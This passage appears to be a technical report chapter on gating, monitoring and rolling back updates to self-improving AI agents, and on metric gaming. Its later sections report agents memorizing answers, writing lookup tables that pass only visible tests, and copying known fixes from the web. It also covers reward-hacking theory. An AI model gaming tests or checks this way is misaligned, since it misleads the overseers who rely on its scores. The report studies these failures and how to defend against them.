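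Each model was judged by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. Two acceptable updates in a row can make both measures worse. If the first lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5, both measures end up 1.25 points lower.

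#### The policies and their results

The study compared six policies:

- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Fixed* approves none.
- *Reset* tests each update against the latest approved version.
- *Baseline* tests it against the original version.
- *BAC* tests it against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.
- *BABR* makes the same comparisons but limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so it can be more lenient after a success.

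In one simulation, every proposal was a trade of the kind just described. In another, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

| Policy | Updates approved, gradual decline | Final sensitivity, gradual decline | Updates approved, rise and fall | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
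| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Blind | not shown | not shown | 98 | 71.1% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

Reset lost about 7 points on both measures when the proposals declined gradually. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly in the other simulation, where the original model was weak. Baseline always compares proposals with the original model, so once the software had improved, Baseline kept approving models that were better than the original but worse than the current one.

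Testing each update against every approved version means that each approved improvement raises the standard and no later approval lowers it. If the tests make no errors, sensitivity cannot fall more than 5 points below the best approved version, however many updates follow. Under Reset, the system can lose up to 5 points of sensitivity with each update.

The additional tests do not use up more of the error budget. BAC tests a proposal against each approved version in order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal is, by definition, unacceptable compared with at least one earlier version. To be accepted, it has to pass the test against that version by luck, and the chance of this is at most the test's error level.

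#### Costs and limits

The protection delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, BAC and Reset both finished with a sensitivity of about 80%, but BAC averaged 75.3% over the whole run and Reset averaged 77.1%. Feng and colleagues concluded that BAC and BABR cannot limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. They suggested a thorough review by experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

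The guarantees also require the ranking of the models to stay roughly constant. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have had 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, which could also affect an agent whose users start asking for different things.

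Running every old version of an agent on every task would soon become too expensive. If quality is measured by a single score, comparing new versions with the original and the best later version provides most of the protection. The operators should choose that best version by rerunning the top-scoring ones, because the highest recorded score is probably partly due to luck. If there are several properties to protect, each may have a different best version.

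### TRUST's 10-point tolerance

TRUST, the gate that limits the share of bad commits, can allow the same kind of decline because its 10-point tolerance applies to each commit separately. Five commits that each lose 9 points would take a system from 80% to 35%, and the false evolution rate would still be zero.

Gao and colleagues' theorem on the final gain accounts for these small losses. It starts with the improvements that the gate accepts, then subtracts the loss from every harmful update the gate accepts, up to 10 points per update, and a term for larger losses. The total loss can therefore grow with the number of commits.

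This did not happen in their experiments, where the score hardly fell at any point in a run under TRUST. A candidate whose true loss is just under 10 points would seldom pass a test with a few hundred tasks, because its results would give very little evidence that the loss is below 10. But these runs had only 30 rounds, and smaller losses pass more easily. Also requiring each candidate to stay within 10 points of the best earlier version would limit the loss over the whole run, not only the loss per commit.

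### HarnessX and the losses that pass@2 hides

A gate can allow this kind of decline even if its rule tolerates no losses. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the records of an agent's runs and edits the agent's harness, for up to 15 rounds. The gate rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent has solved before. The system counts a task as solved if at least one of two independent attempts succeeds, which is its version of pass@2.

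Two attempts hide small losses on the tasks an agent does best. If it solves a task with probability $p$ in one attempt, it succeeds at least once in two attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. Suppose each edit makes ten reliable tasks a little less reliable:

| Harmful edits so far | Success in one attempt | Success in two attempts | Chance that at least one of the ten tasks fails |
|---|---|---|---|
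| 0 | 95% | 99.75% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 99.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 85% | 97.75% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 96.0% | 34% |
| 5 | 70% | 91.0% | 61% |

About 48% of the time, the first three edits all pass the gate. By then the agent has lost 15 points of reliability on these tasks, but its pass@2 score has dropped by less than 4 points. HarnessX's gate also works through a ranked list of candidates and accepts the first that passes, which makes it more likely that a harmful edit will pass by luck.

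#### Six reminders

The clearest case comes from τ³-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and must follow a company's rules. In the telecom part, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the system accepted edits in rounds 2 to 6 that each added another reminder to the agent's instructions. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% of tasks to 100% in round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones.

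In round 7, the review component noted that all five previous edits were of the same type. It approved a sixth anyway, because most of the task changes predicted for the earlier edits had occurred and the gate had recorded no regressions. Compliance then dropped by 14 points to 80.7%. The system recovered by round 9, after its planning component identified the pattern and a new edit replaced all the accumulated reminders.

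*HarnessX* attributes the failure to losses too small for pass@2 to register. That can explain the early rounds, but a 14-point drop in a pass@2 score means that many tasks went from solved to failed. The gate's check before adoption must have missed failures that appeared when the system ran the new harness on the full set of tasks. An anchor would have warned of this earlier, since compliance in round 6 was already 5.3 points below the round 4 version's.

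#### One harness for every task

A longer decline occurred on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research with several tools. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the score peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5%. This 24.3-point drop is well outside the 95% interval for a single round, which is about 8.5 points either way.

The system did much better when it kept several versions of the harness and sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. An edit for one group of tasks could no longer harm another. The score ended at its peak of 87.4%. Both figures probably overstate the agent's ability, because the evolution and the evaluation used the same 103 tasks, but that bias cannot explain why the single harness declined.

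### Decline in the structure of the code

Scores can also stay steady for a while as the code becomes harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 36 programming problems, which have 196 stages in total. At each stage, an agent extends its earlier code to meet a new requirement, without access to the tests. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later adds other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections.

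They define *structural erosion* as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The measure uses *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every added branch or loop. A function $f$ with complexity $CC(f)$ and $SLOC(f)$ lines of code has the mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}.$$

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a harness has a main loop with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and two helper functions with complexity 5 and 25 lines each. The masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8. Splitting the loop into four functions with complexity 5 would reduce erosion to zero, even if the program did the same thing.

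The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of attempts at a problem and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model handled seven command-line options with nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared logic into a helper function.

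Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents' code | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The comparison of growth rates is rough because a step is a whole new feature for the agents but a sampled commit for the human projects, many of which are also far larger and older.

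Telling the agents to avoid wasteful code improved their initial code but did not generally slow its decline. With such a prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion was 0.21 instead of 0.49, but its code passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 9.2% of stages instead of 14.8%. Only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with.

It is less clear how much harm the erosion does. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, and success rates fell, but the later stages may have been harder. Patel and colleagues found that the size and complexity of rewritten functions did not predict whether agents would struggle with them later. Erosion is therefore better as a warning than as a reason to reject an edit. Computing it takes no model calls, so a gate can record it for every commit and compare it with the anchor's value.

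### Monitoring after adoption

Some losses become visible only when the system is in use. *Change-point detection* looks for the moment at which a series of measurements moved to a new level. A simple method for live data is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up shortfalls from a baseline, so many small ones can trigger an alarm together. If $x_t$ is the score on day $t$ and $\mu_0$ is the baseline, the sum starts at zero and changes each day by the rule

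$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k\right).$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary noise from building up, and is often set to half the drop one wants to detect.

Suppose a daily benchmark run has a baseline of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points. To detect a drop of 2 points, the operators set $k = 1$ and $h = 8$. A bad commit just before day 4 lowers the true level to 68%:

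| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 71 | 68 | 70 | 67 | 69 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 67 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The alarm goes off on day 9, the sixth day after the commit. No single score is more than two standard deviations below the baseline, so a rule that requires one very low score would not have triggered.

#### Delay and false alarms

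A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets the damage continue for longer. For this example, a standard approximation gives these averages, assuming that the daily errors are independent and normally distributed:

| Threshold $h$ | Time between false alarms | Delay after a 2-point drop | Delay after a 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 119 days | 6 days | 17 days |
| 8 | 338 days | 8 days | 27 days |
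| 10 | 938 days | 10 days | 38 days |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Three false alarms a year are a minor nuisance if an engineer only has to look at a chart, but a serious problem if every alarm automatically removes a week of commits.

CUSUM can detect a slow decline only if the baseline stays fixed. If the operators reset it each week to the previous week's average, and the system loses 0.8 points a week, the average shortfall is always smaller than the allowance of 1 point and the sum keeps returning to zero. This repeats the mistake of comparing each version only with its predecessor.

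A change at the model's host can also lower the daily score. Running the anchor version on the same tasks each day and tracking the difference between its score and the current version's removes effects that are equal for both. This doubles the number of runs, and the difference is noisier than a single score unless the two versions' errors are correlated.

#### How software firms use change-point detection

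Software companies use related methods on measurements such as speed and memory use. In 2020, David Daly and colleagues at MongoDB, a database company, described replacing fixed thresholds with an algorithm called E-divisive means. It searches the history of a test for the point where the results before and after differ most. It keeps that point if randomly reordering the results rarely produces so large a difference, then searches the results on each side of it in the same way. A person reviews the list of points it finds. The new method greatly reduced false alarms and helped the company find smaller regressions.

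Meta's FBDetect, which its engineers described in 2024, monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of services and can detect regressions as small as 0.005%, partly by measuring individual subroutines. If a subroutine that uses 0.1% of a service's processor time becomes 5% slower, total use rises by only 0.005%, but the 5% change in the subroutine itself is much easier to detect.

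Agent operators can use this idea by monitoring each category of task separately, although each category then has fewer results and more noise. They cannot match the precision, because detecting a loss of 0.005 percentage points in a benchmark score would take about 250 million tasks, by the sample-size formula for a paired test with 10% discordant pairs.

### When users notice first

Internal evaluations can miss a loss that users notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent.

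Engineers introduced these faults, not a system editing itself. One fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to the incident notice that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers made this fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

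Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first, but these did not reveal the problem. According to Anthropic, the evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still succeed. Anthropic also says that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. When complaints surged on 29 August, the company had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

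A bug that affects only some requests is hard to detect from the average score. If it affects 1% of requests and lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points, the average falls by only 0.2 points. Even if it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by only 3.2 points. Counting errors and repeated steps within each run could reveal more than counting completed tasks, because a run in which the agent makes a mistake and recovers still counts as a success.

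### Finding the commit and undoing it

After an alarm, operators usually find the responsible commit by *bisection*. They test the version halfway between the last good one and the current one, then repeat the search in the half that contains the drop. For 20 commits this takes at most five comparisons, but one wrong result sends the search to the wrong half. If each of five comparisons has a 5% chance of error, the search fails about 23% of the time. A 14-point drop is easy to locate, because about 60 tasks per comparison give 80% power when the two versions' results differ on 20% of tasks.

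Bisection assumes that one commit caused most of the loss. If 20 commits each lower the score by 0.8 points, the search will still end at one of them, but undoing that commit recovers only 0.8 points. If repeated searches end at different commits, the loss is probably spread out. In that case, it is better to return to an anchor from before the decline and add the later edits again one at a time, keeping those that still help. The cause may also be missing from the commit history, as with a change to the host's servers, so the operators need a record of those changes too.

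#### When later edits depend on the bad one

Suppose commit 12 lowered the system's score by 5 points, and commits 13 to 20 together raised it by 6. Restoring version 11 would remove the loss and the later gains, leaving the score 1 point lower than it is now. Undoing only commit 12 would gain 5 points if the later edits did not depend on it. But commit 12 may have added a tool that commit 15 calls, or changed the format of a file that commit 18 reads.

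Some of these conflicts stop the program from running, and tests of the harness code can find them. Others only change how the agent behaves. In the telecom case, removing the sixth reminder would have left five that already conflicted, so expected compliance would have been 94.7% rather than 100%. Every accepted edit in HarnessX comes with a list of the components it changes and a version to return to. This makes dependencies easier to trace, though the list covers only the effects the proposer expected.

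Removing one old commit produces a version that nobody has run before, so it should pass the same gate as any other candidate, including a comparison against both the incumbent and the anchor. The operators also have to check the system's stored data. The restored code may be unable to read any notes that the agent has saved in a new format since the bad commit, and notes written under the faulty version may carry its mistakes forward.

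Automatic rollback can undo good updates and miss regressions. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) measured how often its checks made these errors by using deliberately altered versions of agents that change their own skills. In one setting, office-document tasks, the false-rollback rate was 7% and the missed-regression rate was 10%. Across all settings, the average accepted update raised the study's performance index by only 0.42 points, so one missed loss of 2 points would cancel the gains from about five accepted updates.

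## Higher scores without better quality

Anchors and daily monitoring detect a decline only when the score falls. If a system gets better at earning points while its work stays the same or gets worse, these checks show an improvement.

A gate that selects by score favours anything that raises the score, whether that is better work, a lucky run, a stored answer or a trick that satisfies the grader. The proposer doesn't have to intend any of these. In an experiment from *The Little Scientist* (2026), language models wrote 197 programs that look for the DNA patterns to which certain proteins bind. Over most of the range, programs that scored higher on a small test with 15 simulated proteins also scored higher on the full benchmark of 53. This relationship broke down near the top of the small test, and in one of the two groups the program with the best score on the small test did badly on the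 full benchmark. Each program was a single attempt with no feedback from earlier scores, so picking the highest score was enough to cause the problem.

### Luck, fitting and shortcuts

A false gain can come from a *lucky measurement*, from *fitting* to the particular tasks, or from a *shortcut* that satisfies the grader but not the purpose. Different evidence exposes each of them:

| Cause of the gain | Same tasks again | New tasks, same grader | A different check of the purpose |
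|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky measurement | disappears | disappears | disappears |
| Fitting to the tasks | remains | disappears | disappears |
| Shortcut | remains | may remain | disappears |
| Real improvement | remains | remains | remains |

Suppose a candidate leads the incumbent by 8 points. The lead falls to 6 points when both versions run again on the same tasks, to 4 on new tasks with the same grader, and to 1 when experts examine the finished work. About 2 points of the original lead came from luck, 2 from fitting to the original tasks, 3 from a shortcut that the grader rewarded, and 1 from real improvement.

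In practice the steps are less clear. Even with 500 tasks, a drop of 2 points from one step to the next could be noise. The new tasks also have to resemble the old ones, because a real improvement on database bugs may be smaller on graphics bugs.

Fitting and shortcuts are both *metric gaming*, which means raising the measured score without raising the quality it stands for. A careful gate needs no extra checks for luck, because it already uses repeated runs and statistical corrections for candidates that win by chance.

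### When a score can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of a score that invites gaming. They compare a *proxy*, the reward that a system can measure, with the true reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward one can expect from a way of behaving $\pi$. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two possible ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

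$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the true value.

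That safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The two-room proxy gives them 0.9 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.9 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every random mixture of behaviour is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. An agent's success rates vary continuously in the same way, so nearly every benchmark is hackable in this sense.

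*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and that a useful one should set a threshold for the true reward below which gaming has occurred. For a gate, the incumbent's true quality is a natural threshold. The definition requires only that some harmful exchange exists, so a hackable benchmark can still rank the candidates correctly in a given round. How much hackability matters in practice depends on how often proposers find such an exchange.

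### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

The simplest setting for studying this is *autoresearch*, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. A coding agent edits one file, which trains a small language model for five minutes. A second file, which the agent must not change, measures how well the trained model predicts validation text. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the old version. This rule is a greedy gate with no held-out set, although the agent is improving a training program rather than its own harness.

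#### A lucky winner

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) ran a similar loop on two spacecraft-control problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing the settings for training a control program. To check whether the leading configurations had won by luck, they retrained those configurations with ten new *seeds*, the numbers that start the random parts of training. They accepted a result only if its new average beat the original configuration by at least two standard deviations of the original's noise and every run met the safety limits.

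On the docking problem, where a lower score is better, the best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A configuration with a wider network averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and replaced it as the winner. The original configuration had averaged 8.45, so the improvement was real and luck had affected only the choice of winner. The same happened on the other problem, a rendezvous in orbit. The best single run missed its target by 0.094 metres, and the configuration that replaced it missed by 0.101 metres on average, compared with 4.04 metres for the original.

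The audit repeats the training with a fresh seed on the same task. It therefore rules out luck but would not detect a control program that works only under the test conditions.

#### Memorized answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) shows fitting in the same kind of loop. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) worked on a task from a working product. They had to write a program that takes a faulty transcript of someone reciting the Quran, identifies the verses and divides the text between them. The score adds up three kinds of error, so 0 is perfect, and an empty program scores 2. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour.

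In the first study, the loop measured the score on the same 258 recordings the agents could examine, and its failure reports printed the correct verse numbers. Both agents arrived at the same general method. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and declined to write special cases for single recordings. Codex continued and wrote 19 to 41 verse numbers directly into each program, including one entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer.

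For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings, removed the answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out set and gave each run its own clean copy of the files. Codex's programs no longer contained any stored verse numbers.

| Average error (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
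| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out, identifying and dividing verses only | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The third row makes Codex look worse because of one mistake. The held-out set had only two recordings without recitation, and one Codex program failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. On the main task, Codex's programs were better and more consistent on new recordings, even though their scores on visible recordings overstated their performance by more. A large gap between visible and held-out scores therefore suggests that the visible score is too high, but a gate should use the held-out scores to compare two candidates.

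The same agent, given the same instruction to improve a score, memorized answers in all three runs when doing so would raise the score and in none when it wouldn't. The study doesn't show which of the four changes stopped the memorizing, and three runs on one task are little evidence of how either agent behaves elsewhere.

#### Longer runs

The effect grows when the loop runs longer. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran autoresearch loops for 500 rounds on four tasks, including training a small language model and tuning another for school mathematics. By round 300, the average gains measured inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on held-out evaluations. In the language-model task, the prediction error fell by 0.142 on the loop's own validation text but by only 0.058 on other text.

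The held-out evaluations deliberately used different kinds of tasks. For example, the mathematics loop also had to improve results on science questions. A real gain in school arithmetic might not fully carry over to science, so some of the shortfall may be narrow improvement rather than gaming.

He and colleagues also found that the proposer's ideas became less varied. They grouped its edits by purpose and found that the number of active groups fell by 50% to 70%, even though the text of the edits stayed as varied as before. The proposer kept returning to the few kinds of change that reliably raised the score, which a count of changed lines would not have shown.

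### Visible and hidden tests

When an agent writes a whole program, the tests it can see take the place of the benchmark score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how far such tests overstate how well the program works. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test uses all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

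The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. A database program that passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 points.

Nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, so that score could hardly tell them apart. The gap varied much more:

- **Length.** Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, a level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. It rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explains only part of this ($R^2 = 0.21$), since some large programs divide neatly into independent parts.
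- **Model.** Models with lower scores on a general knowledge test had larger gaps. The strongest ones still had some gap.
- **Search.** More rounds of improvement did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

The clearest example of harmful selection comes from a Codex run that built a C compiler. The run first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, Codex wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized each visible test program and returned its stored output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because its visible score was higher, and a greedy gate would have done the same.

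Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts did not work together. In the database case, the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. New tests of single features would miss this fault, so it has the same effect as a shortcut, although the agent may have been unable to build the whole program. SpecBench calls every positive gap "reward hacking", but many gaps reflect unfinished work. The cause matters little for a gate, because the visible score is misleading either way.

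A gap can also arise under close human supervision. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler with a person guiding it, and the compiler had been checked against a respected collection of over 900 test programs, all of them valid. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function with two inputs.

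An earlier study by the same group, included with *SpecBench*, looked at agents that optimize existing code. On 43 tasks, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the hidden measure was the speed of a full training job that used them. Across all settings, 73.8% of optimizations improved the visible measure without improving the hidden one. This can happen without any trick, since speeding up one small step may leave the full job no faster. But the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100, which points to gaming or fitting as well.

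### Looking up the known fix

SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that developers of public projects have already fixed. An agent with internet access may find the fix and copy it. Testing the agent on new tasks from the same kind of project would not expose this shortcut, because those fixes would be public too.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports a test by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. A second model, which did not know which attempts had succeeded, read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The second model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which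 the test environment had included by mistake.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

These figures also show that the model retrieved many fixes it didn't need. About 55 of the original 87.1 points came from retrieved fixes, yet the score fell by only 14 points. If the model still solved the tasks it had solved honestly before, it also solved about three quarters of the tasks where it had previously retrieved a fix. Part of the drop could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

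For a gate, the change in ranking matters more than the size of the drop. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with open access but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% without it. Retrieval could also determine which of two harnesses scores higher. Cursor noticed more attempts at gaming when its prompt told the model to keep working. If a proposer added such an instruction, the score would probably rise, and the proposer would have no evidence that the agent had become better at searching for answers but not at repairing code.

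Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with other suppliers of coding tools and recommends its private benchmark, CursorBench, as less exposed to the problem. But Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the main finding more credible. The 63% figure depends on a model's judgement, while the drops in score come from the benchmark's own tests.

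The audit's result is compatible with the smaller gaps that stronger models had in *SpecBench*, because the two measure different things. A stronger model is better at making the parts of a program work together, which narrows SpecBench's gap, but it is also better at finding an answer that someone left accessible.

### What the remedies catch

**Hidden tasks** expose score gains that come from luck or from fitting the visible tasks. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) uses the strictest form of this check. The researcher collected the held-out data only after the agent's search had ended, so the data could not have influenced the search, and scored the chosen program on it once. But a one-time check cannot guide a gate through hundreds of rounds, and reusing the same hidden set gradually leaks information about it.

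He et al. check the system against an audit set every ten rounds and restore an older version if the gains inside the loop exceed those on the audit set by too much. They measure the final result on a blind set that no part of the loop reads. They also steer the proposer towards neglected kinds of edit and reject near repeats. Together, these measures raised the share of the loop's gains that held up on the blind set by 83.7% in relative terms, with little or no loss of speed inside the loop.

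**More metrics** help if they cover something the existing ones miss. A few invalid programs among the tests would have revealed the supervised compiler's weakness. Showing the agent more tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Reporting each metric separately also helps, since a single total would have hidden Codex's better performance on the recitation task.

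**Reading transcripts** can identify a shortcut that every score misses. It also shows why a score rose, which a held-out score does not. In the recitation study, notes from both agents helped the researchers find a wrong answer in the training data. But there are many transcripts to read, and a model that reads them for people also makes mistakes.

Asking the proposer to review its own work is a weaker version of this. In the code-optimization study, a review after each apparent improvement reduced the share of graphics tasks where only the visible score improved from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of tasks, where agents improved solutions to scheduling and packing problems. The proposer's reward still depended on the visible score, so it had little incentive to act on problems it found in review.

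**Checking the edit for answers** takes less work than reading whole runs. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that inspects each edit before testing it. A separate model compares the edited files with the training questions that the agent had failed, and scores each file from 0 to 1 for how directly it contains those questions and their answers. The system returns an edit to the proposer if a file scores above 0.8 or gains more than five worked examples, and drops the edit if the fault remains after a set number of revisions. On test questions about telecom networks, the system scored 86.9% with this check and 80.1% without it.

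The check targets the fault in Xu's GAIA2 run, where the proposer wrote reference answers into the harness. It cannot detect a shortcut that contains no answers, such as an instruction to search the web for the accepted fix. The 6.8-point difference comes from one model on one dataset, without repeated runs.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-navigation loop that requires **predictions written in advance**. Before each experiment, the proposer must state what it expects and what result would prove it wrong. The text is then locked, and the evaluation stays fixed. Promising results must be repeated with two more random seeds. The loop refuted about three quarters of its own predictions, so it was not just collecting successes. Both versions of the loop in the experiment used these rules, so there is no direct measure of how much gaming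 the rules prevented.

### Does finite evaluation always leave room for gaming?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no set of remedies can close the gap completely. They assume that the quality of a piece of work has $N$ aspects and that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with $K < N$. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide, and its behaviour responds at least partly to the evaluation. If $w_i$ is the true importance of aspect $i$ and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the weights were

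$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers aspect } i, \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than the real goal. Aspects that the evaluation leaves out always lose weight relative to those it covers. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts no more effort into the omitted aspects than it ideally should, and usually less, so the overall result is worse than the best possible one.

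Suppose correctness and ease of maintenance matter equally in a coding agent's work, but a benchmark measures only correctness. Suppose also that quality in each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it, with one unit of effort in total. An equal split is best and gives a total quality of $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and weights of 1, the agent puts 80% of its effort into correctness, and the total is $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} \approx 1.34$, a loss of 5%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the loss is 23%. The theorem guarantees some loss but does not determine its size.

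The argument is stronger for agents with many tools, because tools can also fail in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 tools form 190. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of aspects it covers shrinks towards zero. This reasoning counts every pair equally, but a few pairs may account for most of the harm.

The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, whereas a gate compares a candidate with the incumbent. If an edit in the example doubled the effort available, maintainability would rise from $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ to $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, even though the agent still neglected it. Wang and Huang also accept that work on a measured aspect can improve a related unmeasured one. A system can therefore game its metric somewhat in every round and still improve.

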